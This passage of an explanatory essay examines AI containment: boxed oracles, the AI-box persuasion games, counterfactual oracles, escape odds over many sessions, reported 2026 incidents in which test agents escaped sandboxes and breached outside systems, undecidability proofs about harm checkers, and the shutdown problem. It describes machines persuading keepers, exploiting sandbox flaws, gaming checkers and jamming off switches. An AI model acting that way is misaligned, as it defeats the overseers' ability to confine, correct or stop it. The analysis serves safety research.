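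The second paper, "Thinking Inside the Box" by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, is about oracles in particular. They too would isolate the hardware and reset the machine between questions, so that it could not gradually learn about the person it was talking to. They would limit communication to plain text and set rules in advance about who may ask what. They also considered controls on the oracle's motives, because they did not think physical barriers would be enough. They recommended using the barriers in every case, but found their overall analysis discouraging. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

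Resetting is probably the most useful of these measures, since it takes little effort and prevents the machine from relying on patience, as Vinge's prisoner did. But it erases only the machine's memory. If yesterday's answer persuaded the keeper, she still holds that opinion today, and her next question may reveal it to the machine.

Bostrom added another safeguard in his 2014 book. The keepers build several oracles with slightly different code and information, and a simple mechanism shows people an answer only if all the oracles agree. This should catch an oracle that lies for a reason the others don't share. It works less well if the oracles have the same reason to lie, which is likely if one company trains them all in similar ways.

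### The AI-box games

Most of these safeguards still leave a person reading what the machine writes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, heard people say that they would refuse to let an AI out, and in 2002 he offered to play the AI in a game against them. The two players talked by text for at least two hours. The volunteer, called the gatekeeper, won by keeping the AI in the box. The gatekeeper could ignore any argument, drop out of character or keep saying no. Yudkowsky could not offer bribes or make threats outside the game. Both players agreed to publish the result but never the conversation.

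He promised the first gatekeeper $10 and the second $20 if they held out, and both let him out. He then played three more games in which the gatekeepers stood to lose thousands of dollars if they released him. He won one and lost two, then stopped.

The games refute the strong claim that nobody who had resolved to keep the box shut would open it because of a text conversation. Three people did, though they had not expected to, when an ordinary person had a couple of hours to persuade them. A more persuasive machine would presumably do better.

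These games provide almost no evidence about how often gatekeepers would fail. Three wins out of five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, but they had volunteered because the question interested them. Nobody but the players has read the conversations, so nobody can say whether Yudkowsky's arguments would work on a trained guard, or twice on the same person. The gatekeepers also knew that opening the box would harm no one, so one of them might have opened it out of curiosity, or because a win for the AI would make other people take the danger more seriously. Both of Yudkowsky's defeats came when the gatekeepers had real money to lose, which hints that stakes matter, but three games are too few to tell.

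Institutions that guard something valuable rarely rely on one person's resolve. A bank can require two employees to open its vault, and the keepers of an AI could likewise make sure that nobody who talks to it has the power to release it. The machine would then have to persuade people to persuade other people, which is harder but still possible, since lobbyists do it professionally.

### What twenty answers can carry

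The games allowed free conversation, so a natural remedy is to let the machine say much less. Suppose engineers ask an oracle twenty yes-or-no questions about the design of a power station and then build whatever the answers point to. Each answer halves the number of designs that remain, so twenty answers single out one design from

2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

Engineers who ask a machine twenty yes-or-no questions can use the answers to choose among more than a million power station designs, even though the answers contain less information than three typed characters. Suppose ten of those designs have a weakness that the engineers would not recognise and that would later benefit the machine. Random answers would lead the engineers to build one of the ten about once in 100,000 attempts, but a machine that knows which designs have the weakness can make sure they build one.

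A narrow channel protects people only if they have checked every option it can select. Nobody can check the roughly one million designs that twenty yes-or-no questions can select from, but three questions would leave only eight, and engineers could study each one before asking. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, used this idea for one of two designs, a low-bandwidth oracle that can transmit only a small amount of information. Its keepers might, for example, draw up a short list of acceptable answers and have the machine pick one.

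Their other design deals with the motive for manipulation. Suppose an oracle earns a point whenever its forecast of a share price comes true. An honest forecast is right 70 per cent of the time. But if the oracle forecasts a crash, investors who read the forecast will sell, and the crash will happen 95 per cent of the time. The oracle therefore earns more points by causing a crash than by forecasting honestly.

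The *counterfactual oracle* removes this advantage. After each answer, a random device decides whether to seal it so that nobody reads it. A computer later compares each sealed answer with what happened, and the oracle earns points only for these answers. If nobody reads a forecast of a crash, it comes true perhaps 10 per cent of the time. So if the device seals one answer in a hundred, the honest forecast earns an average of 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 points and the manipulative one 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. People read the other 99 answers and benefit from their honesty.

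The counterfactual oracle answers Russell's worry about an oracle's incentives more directly than stronger isolation would. It works only for questions whose answers someone can check later without having read the oracle's answer, which includes share prices but not the best constitution for a new country. Its forecasts also describe a world in which nobody has read them, which may differ from the real one. And the machine must aim only for a high score on its present answer. If it also aimed for a high score next month, it could use the answers people read today to influence next month's questions. The design therefore depends on motivation selection, which is uncertain in a trained network.

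### Many sessions

Even a very good box may fail if people use it often enough. Suppose each session with a contained machine has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending in an escape, and the sessions are independent, so that one tells nothing about the next. The chance of getting through 1,000 sessions without an escape is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

An escape therefore becomes more likely than not after 693 sessions. The table gives the chance of no escape for other cases.

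| Chance of escape per session | 50 sessions | 1,000 sessions | 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.95% | 99% | 90% |

The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Suppose instead that the box has a 0.1 per cent chance of having a flaw that would let the machine out in the first session, and a 99.9 per cent chance of being perfect. The chance of 1,000 sessions without an escape is then also 99.9 per cent, because a box that holds in the first session will hold in all of them. Real boxes probably lie between the two cases. The risk will fall over time if the keepers repair the flaws they find, and rise if the machine remembers its failed attempts, which is another reason to reset the machine.

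### Long enough to learn

Defenders of containment can accept all this and answer that the box doesn't have to hold for ever. If each session carries a 0.1 per cent risk of escape, there is a 95 per cent chance of getting through fifty sessions without one, and that might be enough to learn how to build a safer machine. This reply is consistent with Yampolskiy's modest claim about delay and with the hope of the reading group on Bostrom's book that a restrained AI might be useful enough in the meantime.

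Whether isolation works depends on what people want to learn from the machine. Suppose mathematicians give it a conjecture and ask for a proof. A simple program that people fully understand checks each step and reports only whether the proof is valid. If it is, the mathematicians learn that the conjecture is true. A machine that meant to deceive them would gain very little, because a false proof fails the check. Most of what people would want to know about a dangerous machine can't be checked this way. If they ask it how to make its successor safe, they have to judge an answer they could not have written, and the machine may have a reason to give a wrong one. They could also watch how it behaves, but it might behave well only until it is powerful enough to resist them, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

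The reply also assumes that the owner of the box will keep it shut. Most of the literature on containment is about whether a machine could break out, but an owner may have good reasons to open the box himself. Vinge thought that building in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. Isolation has the same drawback. The drug company with the isolated oracle waits for its chemists to test each molecule, while a rival connects its AI to an automated laboratory and tests hundreds a week. After a year or two, the first company's shareholders will want to know why it is so slow, and the oracle's clean record will make the precautions look unnecessary.

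Something like this has happened without anyone deciding on it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, now sell agents that browse the web, write software and run it on their customers' computers. These companies mostly use strict isolation for testing, including tests of whether a model can break into computer systems. This is sensible because people want to know about such an ability before they release a model, but it also means that the isolated models have often just been asked to attack something.

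### The incidents of 2026

Nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, AFP reported in August ("Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report"). Three of Anthropic's models gained access to three other organisations' systems during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in July ("Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests").

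Hugging Face detected the attack on its own, before it knew whose agents were responsible. The company announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire intrusion and reached some of its internal databases and service credentials, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR's investigation found the attack lasted six days and involved far more agents than the one or two first suspected. The Greek news site Newsbeast's *Αδέξιο και πρόχειρο, αλλά ασταμάτητο* ("clumsy and sloppy, but unstoppable") adds that Hugging Face took three days to detect the agents and then had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure.

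Anthropic found its own cases by reviewing its records and announced them on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

The two companies' test environments failed in different ways. Anthropic's, which it ran with an outside firm called Irregular, was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic blamed a "configuration error", as quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). The models did not have to break through anything, and Axios reported that they had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. According to The Week's *AI security concerns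 mount after Anthropic reveals Claude AI ‘hacked’ 3 organisations* (2026), Anthropic saw the breaches as an operational failure, not as an AI deliberately pursuing its own goal. OpenAI's environment did have a working barrier, but its agents got past it through a previously unknown flaw.

A company can prevent the first kind of failure with ordinary care, for example by having someone test the connection before every run. Such care would not have helped OpenAI, because a company cannot check for a flaw it does not know about. To guard against unknown flaws, engineers can add further barriers behind the first, watch for unusual activity and prove mathematically that parts of the design are sound, although one theorem in computer science appears to limit what any general check could establish. The two kinds of failure also differ in how closely they match the case described by Vinge, who imagined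 a prisoner clever enough to defeat his keepers. Anthropic's models met no obstacle that required cleverness. OpenAI's case is closer to his, though its agents found a fault in a machine and did not talk anyone into releasing them.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and identified three incidents, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). If each incident was a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000, far lower than the 0.1 per cent in the example of repeated sessions, which would have produced about 141 incidents. But developers carry out so many runs that even the lower rate led to three breaches within months.

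None of these systems was a superintelligence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face moved at superhuman speed and did some impressive technical work. But they repeated steps they had already finished, lost track of what they were doing and failed to cover their tracks, according to Newsbeast. Specialists removed them within hours of finding them. The weaknesses that Anthropic's models exploited were basic.

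Pessimists can fairly point out that a box that fails against clumsy agents would do worse against a machine that doesn't make their mistakes. But these boxes were also much weaker than those Yampolskiy or Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed. The companies had given their models software tools and asked them to practise breaking into computers, whereas an oracle would have no tools and could only answer questions. To test the 2012 proposals, a developer would have to build that kind of box, put a capable model in it and accept that the model could do little there.

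## Does the theory of computation prove that containment is impossible?

People who keep a capable machine in a box must at some point decide whether to let it act. Ideally, they would have a program that could read the machine's code and always determine correctly whether running it would harm anyone. In a 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that nobody can write such a program, because it would solve a problem that Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. The 2021 journal version, which has the same title, keeps the proof but adds several concessions. The proof is correct, and readers can follow it without knowing any computer science, but it is much less clear that it shows containment is impossible.

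### Programs that may never stop

A *Turing machine* is an imaginary, very simple computer. It has an endless tape divided into cells with one symbol in each, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a fixed number of internal states. A table of rules determines each step. For example, if the machine is in state A and reads a 0, it might write a 1, move one cell to the right and go into state B. The machine stops, or *halts*, when the table has no rule for its current state and the symbol it reads. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which computer scientists generally accept, such a machine can carry out any calculation that any computer can. Turing showed that a single *universal* machine can imitate any other if its tape starts with a description of that machine. A laptop similarly runs whatever program its owner loads, though its memory is finite.

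Some programs halt and others run for ever. A program that counts down from ten to zero halts, while one that counts upwards from ten until it reaches nine does not. The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program will halt on a given input. Running the program settles the question only if it halts, because a program that is still running after a year might halt the next day.

Turing's proof starts by supposing that someone has written a program, Halts, that always correctly predicts whether a program will eventually stop. We can then write another program, Contrary, which runs Halts on Contrary's own text and does the opposite of what Halts predicts. If Halts predicts that Contrary will stop, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Halts predicts an endless loop, Contrary stops. Halts is wrong either way, so no program can be right every time. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025),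 in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare Halts to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will ever have a sequel. The catalogue fails when an author looks up her own book and does the opposite of what it lists.

A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every possible input. Some cases can still be easy, and anyone can see that the countdown from ten will halt. Rice's 1953 theorem extends Turing's result to nearly every question about what programs do. It applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as whether the program ever outputs the letter X. It does not apply to properties of the program's text, such as whether it contains a particular command, which a checker can look up.

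### The proof about harm

Alfonseca and colleagues define a function Harm(R, D), where R is a program and D is its input. Harm returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise. Another function, Control(R, D), blocks the program if Harm returns TRUE and lets it run otherwise. Control depends entirely on Harm, so the proof only has to show that nobody can write Harm. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that somebody has written it, and then argue as follows.

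1. Take any Turing machine T and any input I.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm that runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, carries out HarmHumans, a routine that harms people.
3. Running T on I is only a calculation and harms nobody. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts on I, and never gets as far as HarmHumans if T does not.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm, with T and I as the input. TRUE means that T halts on I, and FALSE means that it runs for ever.

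Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every machine and every input, which Turing proved impossible. For example, suppose T searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and remains unproved, says that no such number exists. HaltHarm would harm people only if the conjecture were false, so Harm would have to resolve one of the oldest open problems in mathematics before it could let the program run.

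The proof so far does not involve intelligence. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the superintelligence's program can imitate a universal Turing machine. They also assume that its input, the state of the world, can include any program such a machine could run, and that its programming language contains at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

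A superintelligence could plausibly imitate any Turing machine T, since a patient person with pencil and paper can. That person could also hurt someone, but it does not follow that she will do so when her calculation ends. The proof requires a machine that would actually run T and then harm people if T halted. Alfonseca and colleagues give their superintelligence both abilities without showing that every useful design would combine them in this way.

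Their definition of containment is also unusually demanding. A machine counts as containable only if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and *allows it to act otherwise*. A vault that never opens would contain a machine in the ordinary sense but fail this definition, because it also blocks harmless actions. The theorem is therefore about perfectly deciding when to let a machine act, and has no bearing on how securely the machine can be confined. The proof even assumes perfect confinement when it treats T as unable to harm anyone while T runs.

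### A checker that can refuse

The theorem rules out a checker that always gives an answer and never wrongly approves or blocks a program. But the keepers of a dangerous machine can usually tolerate blocking a harmless program, because they lose only its usefulness. They can therefore use a cautious checker, which lets a program run only after establishing that it is safe.

Suppose the checker first reads the program's text and continues only if every loop has a fixed maximum number of rounds and no part of the program calls itself. Such a program has to stop. For example, if a loop of 100 rounds sits inside a loop of 50, the instructions in the inner loop run at most 5,000 times. But a program can still do harm before it stops, so the checker then simulates it on every possible input and looks for forbidden commands. If the only input is a temperature in whole degrees from −50 to 149, there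 are 200 inputs, and the inner instructions run at most 200 × 5,000 = 1,000,000 times in all. A computer can check all of these runs in moments.

If the list of forbidden commands is complete, this checker never clears a dangerous program. HaltHarm does not defeat it. If T contains a loop without a fixed bound, the checker blocks HaltHarm. Otherwise, it simulates T to the end and finds the harm. But it also rejects many harmless programs.

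| Harmless program | Why the checker rejects it |
|---|---|
| A thermostat that adjusts the heating for as long as the power is on | Its owner wants it to run indefinitely |
| A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by dividing until the remainder is zero | It always stops, but its loop has no fixed number of rounds |
| A program that halves even numbers, and triples odd ones and adds one, until it reaches 1 | Nobody has proved that it stops for every starting number |
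| A search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture that prints "hello" if it finds one | It may never stop, though it is harmless either way |

Programmers can rewrite some of these programs so that the checker accepts them. The common-divisor program never needs more than 15 divisions for numbers below 1,000, so they can write that limit into the loop. They can do the same for the halving and tripling program, which takes at most 178 steps from any starting number below 1,000. The thermostat could run for one day at a time, with its owner restarting it every morning, but somebody would then have to make sure that a long series of safe days is also safe.

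No amount of such work would get every harmless program accepted. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves this for a checker that may answer "don't know" but is never wrong. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own text, loops for ever if the answer is "well-behaved", and halts otherwise. "Well-behaved" here means that the program halts, so giving that answer would make it false. Since the checker is never wrong, it cannot give that answer, and the program halts. People who trust the checker can work this out, but the checker can never certify it.

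*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends the limit to checkers for AI agents, and adds that more powerful computers would not remove it. Even an imaginary machine that could solve the ordinary halting problem could not solve the halting problem for machines like itself, so a superintelligent checker would face the same kind of limit as an ordinary one. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) finds that, above some level of complexity, no fixed verifier can certify everything that complies with a given policy. It recommends moving towards proof-based verification. A developer might, for instance, supply a proof with each program, so that the checker only had to confirm each step rather than find the proof itself.

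An operator has less reason than a mathematician to worry about these results. The program that defeats the 2025 checker is written only to contradict it, so an operator loses nothing by refusing to run it. The operator does need the checker to accept the programs it wants to use. The theorems don't determine whether it will, because that depends on how people write those programs.

### What a proof of safety would have to cover

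Alfonseca and colleagues expected critics to bring up *formal verification*, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification. They answered that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used to schedule trains. A superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They thought people who wanted its help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not avoid building it this way.

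Their point about the world is much stronger than their point about the language, which is weak because a countdown from ten is easy to verify in any language. A railway engineer can specify that no two trains may be on the same stretch of track at the same time. Nobody knows how to write such a specification for preventing harm to humans, because whether a sentence or a new molecule harms anyone depends on what people do with it. Formal verification would have found the fault in Intel's Pentium chip because arithmetic provides an exact specification. We would lack a specification for harm even if every program halted, so this problem has nothing to do with the halting problem.

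Melo and colleagues have published the most direct reply to the undecidability argument. They accept that no algorithm can judge every possible AI, but point out that developers can choose which AI to build. Developers could start with a few operations that they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. A feed-forward neural network, for example, always halts because it has a fixed number of layers and does a fixed amount of arithmetic. In principle, a checker could then test it on every input.

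In practice, the checker could not test every input. An input of 100 bits, or about twelve typed characters, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, which is about 1.27 × 10³⁰. At a billion tests per second, the checker would need about 40 trillion years. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a result by Agarwal that checking such networks over all inputs is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But the paper also says that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the word "unverifiable" rather than "undecidable" because an algorithm that takes trillions of years to answer a question is as useless to an operator as no algorithm at all.

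Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the output instead of verifying the network. A separate program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. For example, suppose a network estimates the probability that a photograph shows a cat but sometimes outputs a number above 1. A final step that reduces any such number to 1 guarantees that the result never exceeds 1, whatever the network does. But a judge of power-station designs would have to recognise dangerous ones, and Melo and colleagues admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

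The halting problem arises again with agents. Software cuts off a language model's answer after a fixed number of steps, but an agent runs the model repeatedly and uses each result in the next step, so nothing guarantees that the process will end. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They note that this makes the agent's safety decidable but doesn't make the agent safe. An agent could do a lot of harm before the counter ran out.

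Watching a program for a limited time is also a poor test. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) points out that for any program and any number of steps, there is a copy that wastes that many steps and then behaves exactly like the original. Testers who watch the copy for only that long learn nothing about what it does later. A time limit protects only if it applies wherever the program runs.

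Engineers can also try to verify the box instead of the machine inside it. They would have to prove that none of the commands available to the machine can open a network connection, whatever the machine computes. Neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's prevents them from proving this, because the box is a program they choose and can keep small. The proof would not cover a defect in the processor or a keeper who acts on bad advice, but it could rule out software flaws like the one through which OpenAI's agents escaped, if the flaw was in the part the engineers had verified.

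### Busy beavers

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard containment is with the *busy beaver* problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. In one version, the task is to find which Turing machine with n states and two symbols runs longest before halting when started on a blank tape. The number of steps it takes is S(n). For one to four states, S(n) is 1, 6, 21 and 107. No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape. One could run any n-state machine for S(n) steps, and if it had not halted by then, it never would.

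Both versions of the paper treated the five-state case as unsolved. The longest-running five-state machine known to halt, found in 1989, took 47,176,870 steps. About 40 others appeared to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. Alfonseca and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that judging whether a superintelligence could do harm would be even harder, because a superintelligence would be far larger than a five-state machine.

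Volunteers settled the five-state case in 2024, as Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) report in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*. They proved that the machine that had held the record since 1989 was the winner. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had solved the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove this. A leading conference on the theory of computing had accepted the paper by February 2026, according to the bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026).

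There are nearly 17 trillion five-state machines, but the volunteers had only 181,385,789 to judge after leaving out duplicates and rules that a machine never reaches. No universal method exists, so they wrote a series of programs called deciders. Each decider returned HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN, and the volunteers passed the unknown cases on to the next one. No decider could settle the last thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these began repeating itself only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The volunteers checked the whole proof with Coq, a program for verifying mathematics. Coq is itself a cautious checker, since it accepts only programs that it can establish will stop.

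The deciders also contradict a remark by Alfonseca and colleagues that a harm checker must simulate the program it examines. Nobody can simulate an endless run to the end, so most of the deciders look for a set of situations that includes the starting point, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never halts. Similarly, if a robot vacuum cleaner starts in the bedroom and no move from inside the bedroom takes it outside, we know it will never fall down the stairs in the hall without having to predict its path.

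The six-state case remains open. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 undecided machines on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent ones once. Whether one of them, Antihydra, halts depends on a sequence that starts at 8. An even number n is followed by 3n/2 and an odd number n by (3n − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. Antihydra halts only if the count of odd numbers ever exceeds twice the count of even ones. The volunteers put the chance of this at less than one in a number with 224 million digits, but they can't prove that it will never happen. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), though they note that such predictions have a long tradition.

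Some particular cases may be impossible to settle, not just hard. Researchers have built a 748-state machine that halts only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, a theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that they cannot prove their own consistency, so mathematicians who use only those axioms can never prove that this machine runs for ever.

The journal version of the Alfonseca paper acknowledges that people can solve the busy beaver problem for machines of a given size n, but adds that the method must grow more complex without limit as n increases. That is true if the method has to judge every machine of that size. A developer needs a proof about only one program, and can write that program so that a proof is possible. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty, since a million-line program whose loops all have fixed bounds will halt, while nobody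 knows whether Antihydra, a Turing machine with six states, ever does. The busy beaver comparison fits trained networks better, because nobody writes them with a proof in mind, and judging one is much closer to judging an arbitrary program.

### The press release

Two of the paper's six authors, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan, worked at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* announced that the team had shown it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". Further down, the announcement gives the narrower result, that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world. This result is narrower because "control" also covers a machine's goals, incentives and off switch, which the theorem does not address.

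The announcement also omits an important concession. According to the journal article, if people accept approximate answers, they can at best make the error rate as small as they like, but never zero. The cautious checker shows that all of these errors can be false alarms.

In the announcement, Rahwan explains that users of a containment algorithm might not know whether it was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain the harmful AI, which would make the algorithm unusable. A deadline would solve this. If users block every program the algorithm has not cleared within an hour, they always get a decision, though they also block some harmless programs.

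The announcement also repeats the paper's claim that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because Rice's theorem applies to intelligence as well as harm. By the same reasoning, no algorithm can determine from the code of an arbitrary program whether it plays chess well, but people found out which programs did by playing against them.

The press office and the paper's title both contributed to the exaggeration. In the preprint and the journal version alike, the title states without qualification that superintelligence cannot be contained. The journal version's abstract is worded more carefully than the preprint's, saying that "total containment" is impossible where the preprint had "such containment".

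### From "not fully" to "not enough"

In a 2020 survey, Yampolskiy sets out to prove a broader claim, that nobody can fully control advanced AI. Computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before putting much work into it, and he found no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is. But he also quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who replies that early failures to solve a problem are little evidence of its difficulty unless they produce a proof of impossibility. He quotes Yudkowsky too, who distinguishes between a mathematical proof that something is impossible and the feeling that "I can't see any way to do that".

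His proof goes through the four senses of control he illustrated with the self-driving car. Against explicit control, he offers the order "Disobey!" Whether a machine obeys this order or disobeys it, it has not done as it was told. This shows that no machine can carry out every sentence phrased as an order. It doesn't show much about control, because a car that ignored "Disobey!" could still stop when its passenger next told it to.

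His argument against delegated control is stronger. Suppose a machine acts on what people would want if they were much wiser. He argues that it would serve those imagined people, whose values might differ so much from ours that we would be neither safe nor in charge. He regards implicit and aligned control as compromises between the two extremes, with no guarantee of either safety or control. He also cites impossibility results from other fields, past failures of AI, and the danger of malicious people. Finally, he reproduces another writer's argument that proving one AI safe would not protect the world, because somebody could remove the safeguards from a copy and distribute it. This seriously limits what formal verification can achieve, even when it succeeds.

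Even if he is right that nobody can have complete safety and complete control at once, the theorems do not support his further claim that partial safety is not enough where extinction is possible. A risk that cannot be zero could still be as low as one in a billion. A risk that never reaches zero also does not have to add up to disaster over time. If the chance of a catastrophe were 0.1 per cent in the first year and halved every year after that, the total chance would never reach 0.2 per cent.

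People already live without proofs of this kind. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Yampolskiy himself accepts that people could give up some of a system's capability for more control, and that the result could be very beneficial with "only a limited degree of risk". His disagreement with more optimistic researchers therefore seems to be partly about how much risk is acceptable.

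A better reason to worry about small error rates is that a hostile machine could look for the checker's errors. Suppose that a checker wrongly clears one dangerous program in a million. This may be good enough for software from people who mean no harm. But a machine that wanted to get a dangerous program past the checker could consider ten million of them, and about ten would pass.

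## Can a machine be designed to accept being switched off?

A machine with no reason to resist its operators would not look for errors in the program that checks it. Some researchers have therefore tried to design a machine that accepts being switched off, so that people need not rely on confinement or a checking program to control one that resists. A machine with a fixed objective usually gains by disabling its off switch, so the researchers have to change either the objective or how certain the machine is about it.

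An AI is *corrigible* if it is disposed to accept correction and shutdown by its operators. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set four requirements for such a machine. It must tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It must repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it rewrites itself or builds other machines. They thought that failing to make a machine corrigible would be reason enough to abandon a project.

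One obvious method is to penalize the machine whenever it blocks its switch or deceives anyone. Soares and colleagues rejected this because it would give the machine a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the designers' definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They saw no sense in building a machine that looks for such loopholes, even if it would probably fail to find one.

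### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues studied a small model in which the machine acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the machine acts again. The designers have one scoring rule for normal work and another that rewards a safe shutdown. They must combine the two so that the machine meets five conditions:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
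2. It does not try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
4. It builds other machines only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal work as well as it can.

Suppose the machine gets a reward of 10 for its work, and there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will press the shutdown button. If the reward for shutting down is 4, its expected reward is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 when it leaves the button alone. If jamming the button lowers its reward by 1, it gets 9 by doing so, and it jams the button. If the reward for shutting down is 15, its expected reward is 11.5 when it leaves the button alone and 15 when it makes sure that someone presses it, so it might do something alarming on purpose. Setting the shutdown reward at 10 removes both incentives.

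The right reward doesn't stay at 10, however. If the machine wins a lottery that lets it do far more work, shutdown suddenly costs it more, and it has a reason to jam the button again. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had a method called *utility indifference* that keeps adjusting the reward. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the machine receives its shutdown score plus a compensation equal to

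(what it expects from its work if nobody presses the button) − (what it expects its shutdown score to be if someone does).

The shutdown score cancels out, so the machine's expected total is the same whether or not someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that such a machine will not sacrifice even a little work to change the chance of a press.

The same proof implies that the machine will not sacrifice any work to keep the button effective. Suppose it is writing the software for the cranes on a building site, and a version that obeys the stop button would take slightly longer to write than one that ignores it. The machine will write the version that ignores the button.

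| Crane software | Work done if nobody presses the button | Shutdown score if someone does | Compensation | Total if someone does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Obeys the button | 99.9 | 0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

The designers set a heavy penalty for cranes that keep moving after a shutdown, but the compensation cancels it. The machine therefore builds cranes that nobody can stop, for the sake of 0.1 units of work. A larger penalty would not help, because the compensation would grow with it.

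The method also gives the machine a reason to do what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose the machine earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only after heads, so the machine expects 10 if there is no press, and the compensation gives it 10 if there is one. It therefore builds the arm. A machine that could not reach its button might instead arrange to do something destructive after every disappointment, so that people would press the button.

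Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might solve the coin problem. They expected the crane problem to be harder, because the whole method depends on compensation. Armstrong's version avoids the crane problem, but its machine acts as if it held false beliefs and so takes bad gambles. None of the proposals that Soares and colleagues examined met all five conditions. *Utility indifference*, an entry in the online alignment reference Arbital, poses the same problem for a switch that replaces one goal with another. A solution would therefore let designers correct a machine as well as stop it.

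Designers would also have to define what counts as shutting down. A machine that runs on a single computer can save its state and cut the power. But if a machine is halfway through putting up a building, stopping every crane at once might endanger the people underneath, while taking the building down safely could keep parts of the machine running for days.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes dropping the third condition and giving the machine the goal of being shut down. If such a machine escaped its designers' control, it would press its own shutdown button, and the designers would learn that it had an ability they had missed. Soares and colleagues had warned that such a machine would manipulate people into switching it off, but Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious. That seems right if the machine can easily reach its button. If the designers lock the button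 away, frightening them into pressing it may be the machine's quickest way to be shut down.

### Interruptions during training

In 2016 Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Armstrong, then at Oxford, studied a narrower problem. Many machines learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns to prefer the actions that bring more reward. An operator may have to interrupt such a machine many times while it is learning. If each interruption reduces its reward, the machine may learn to avoid being interrupted.

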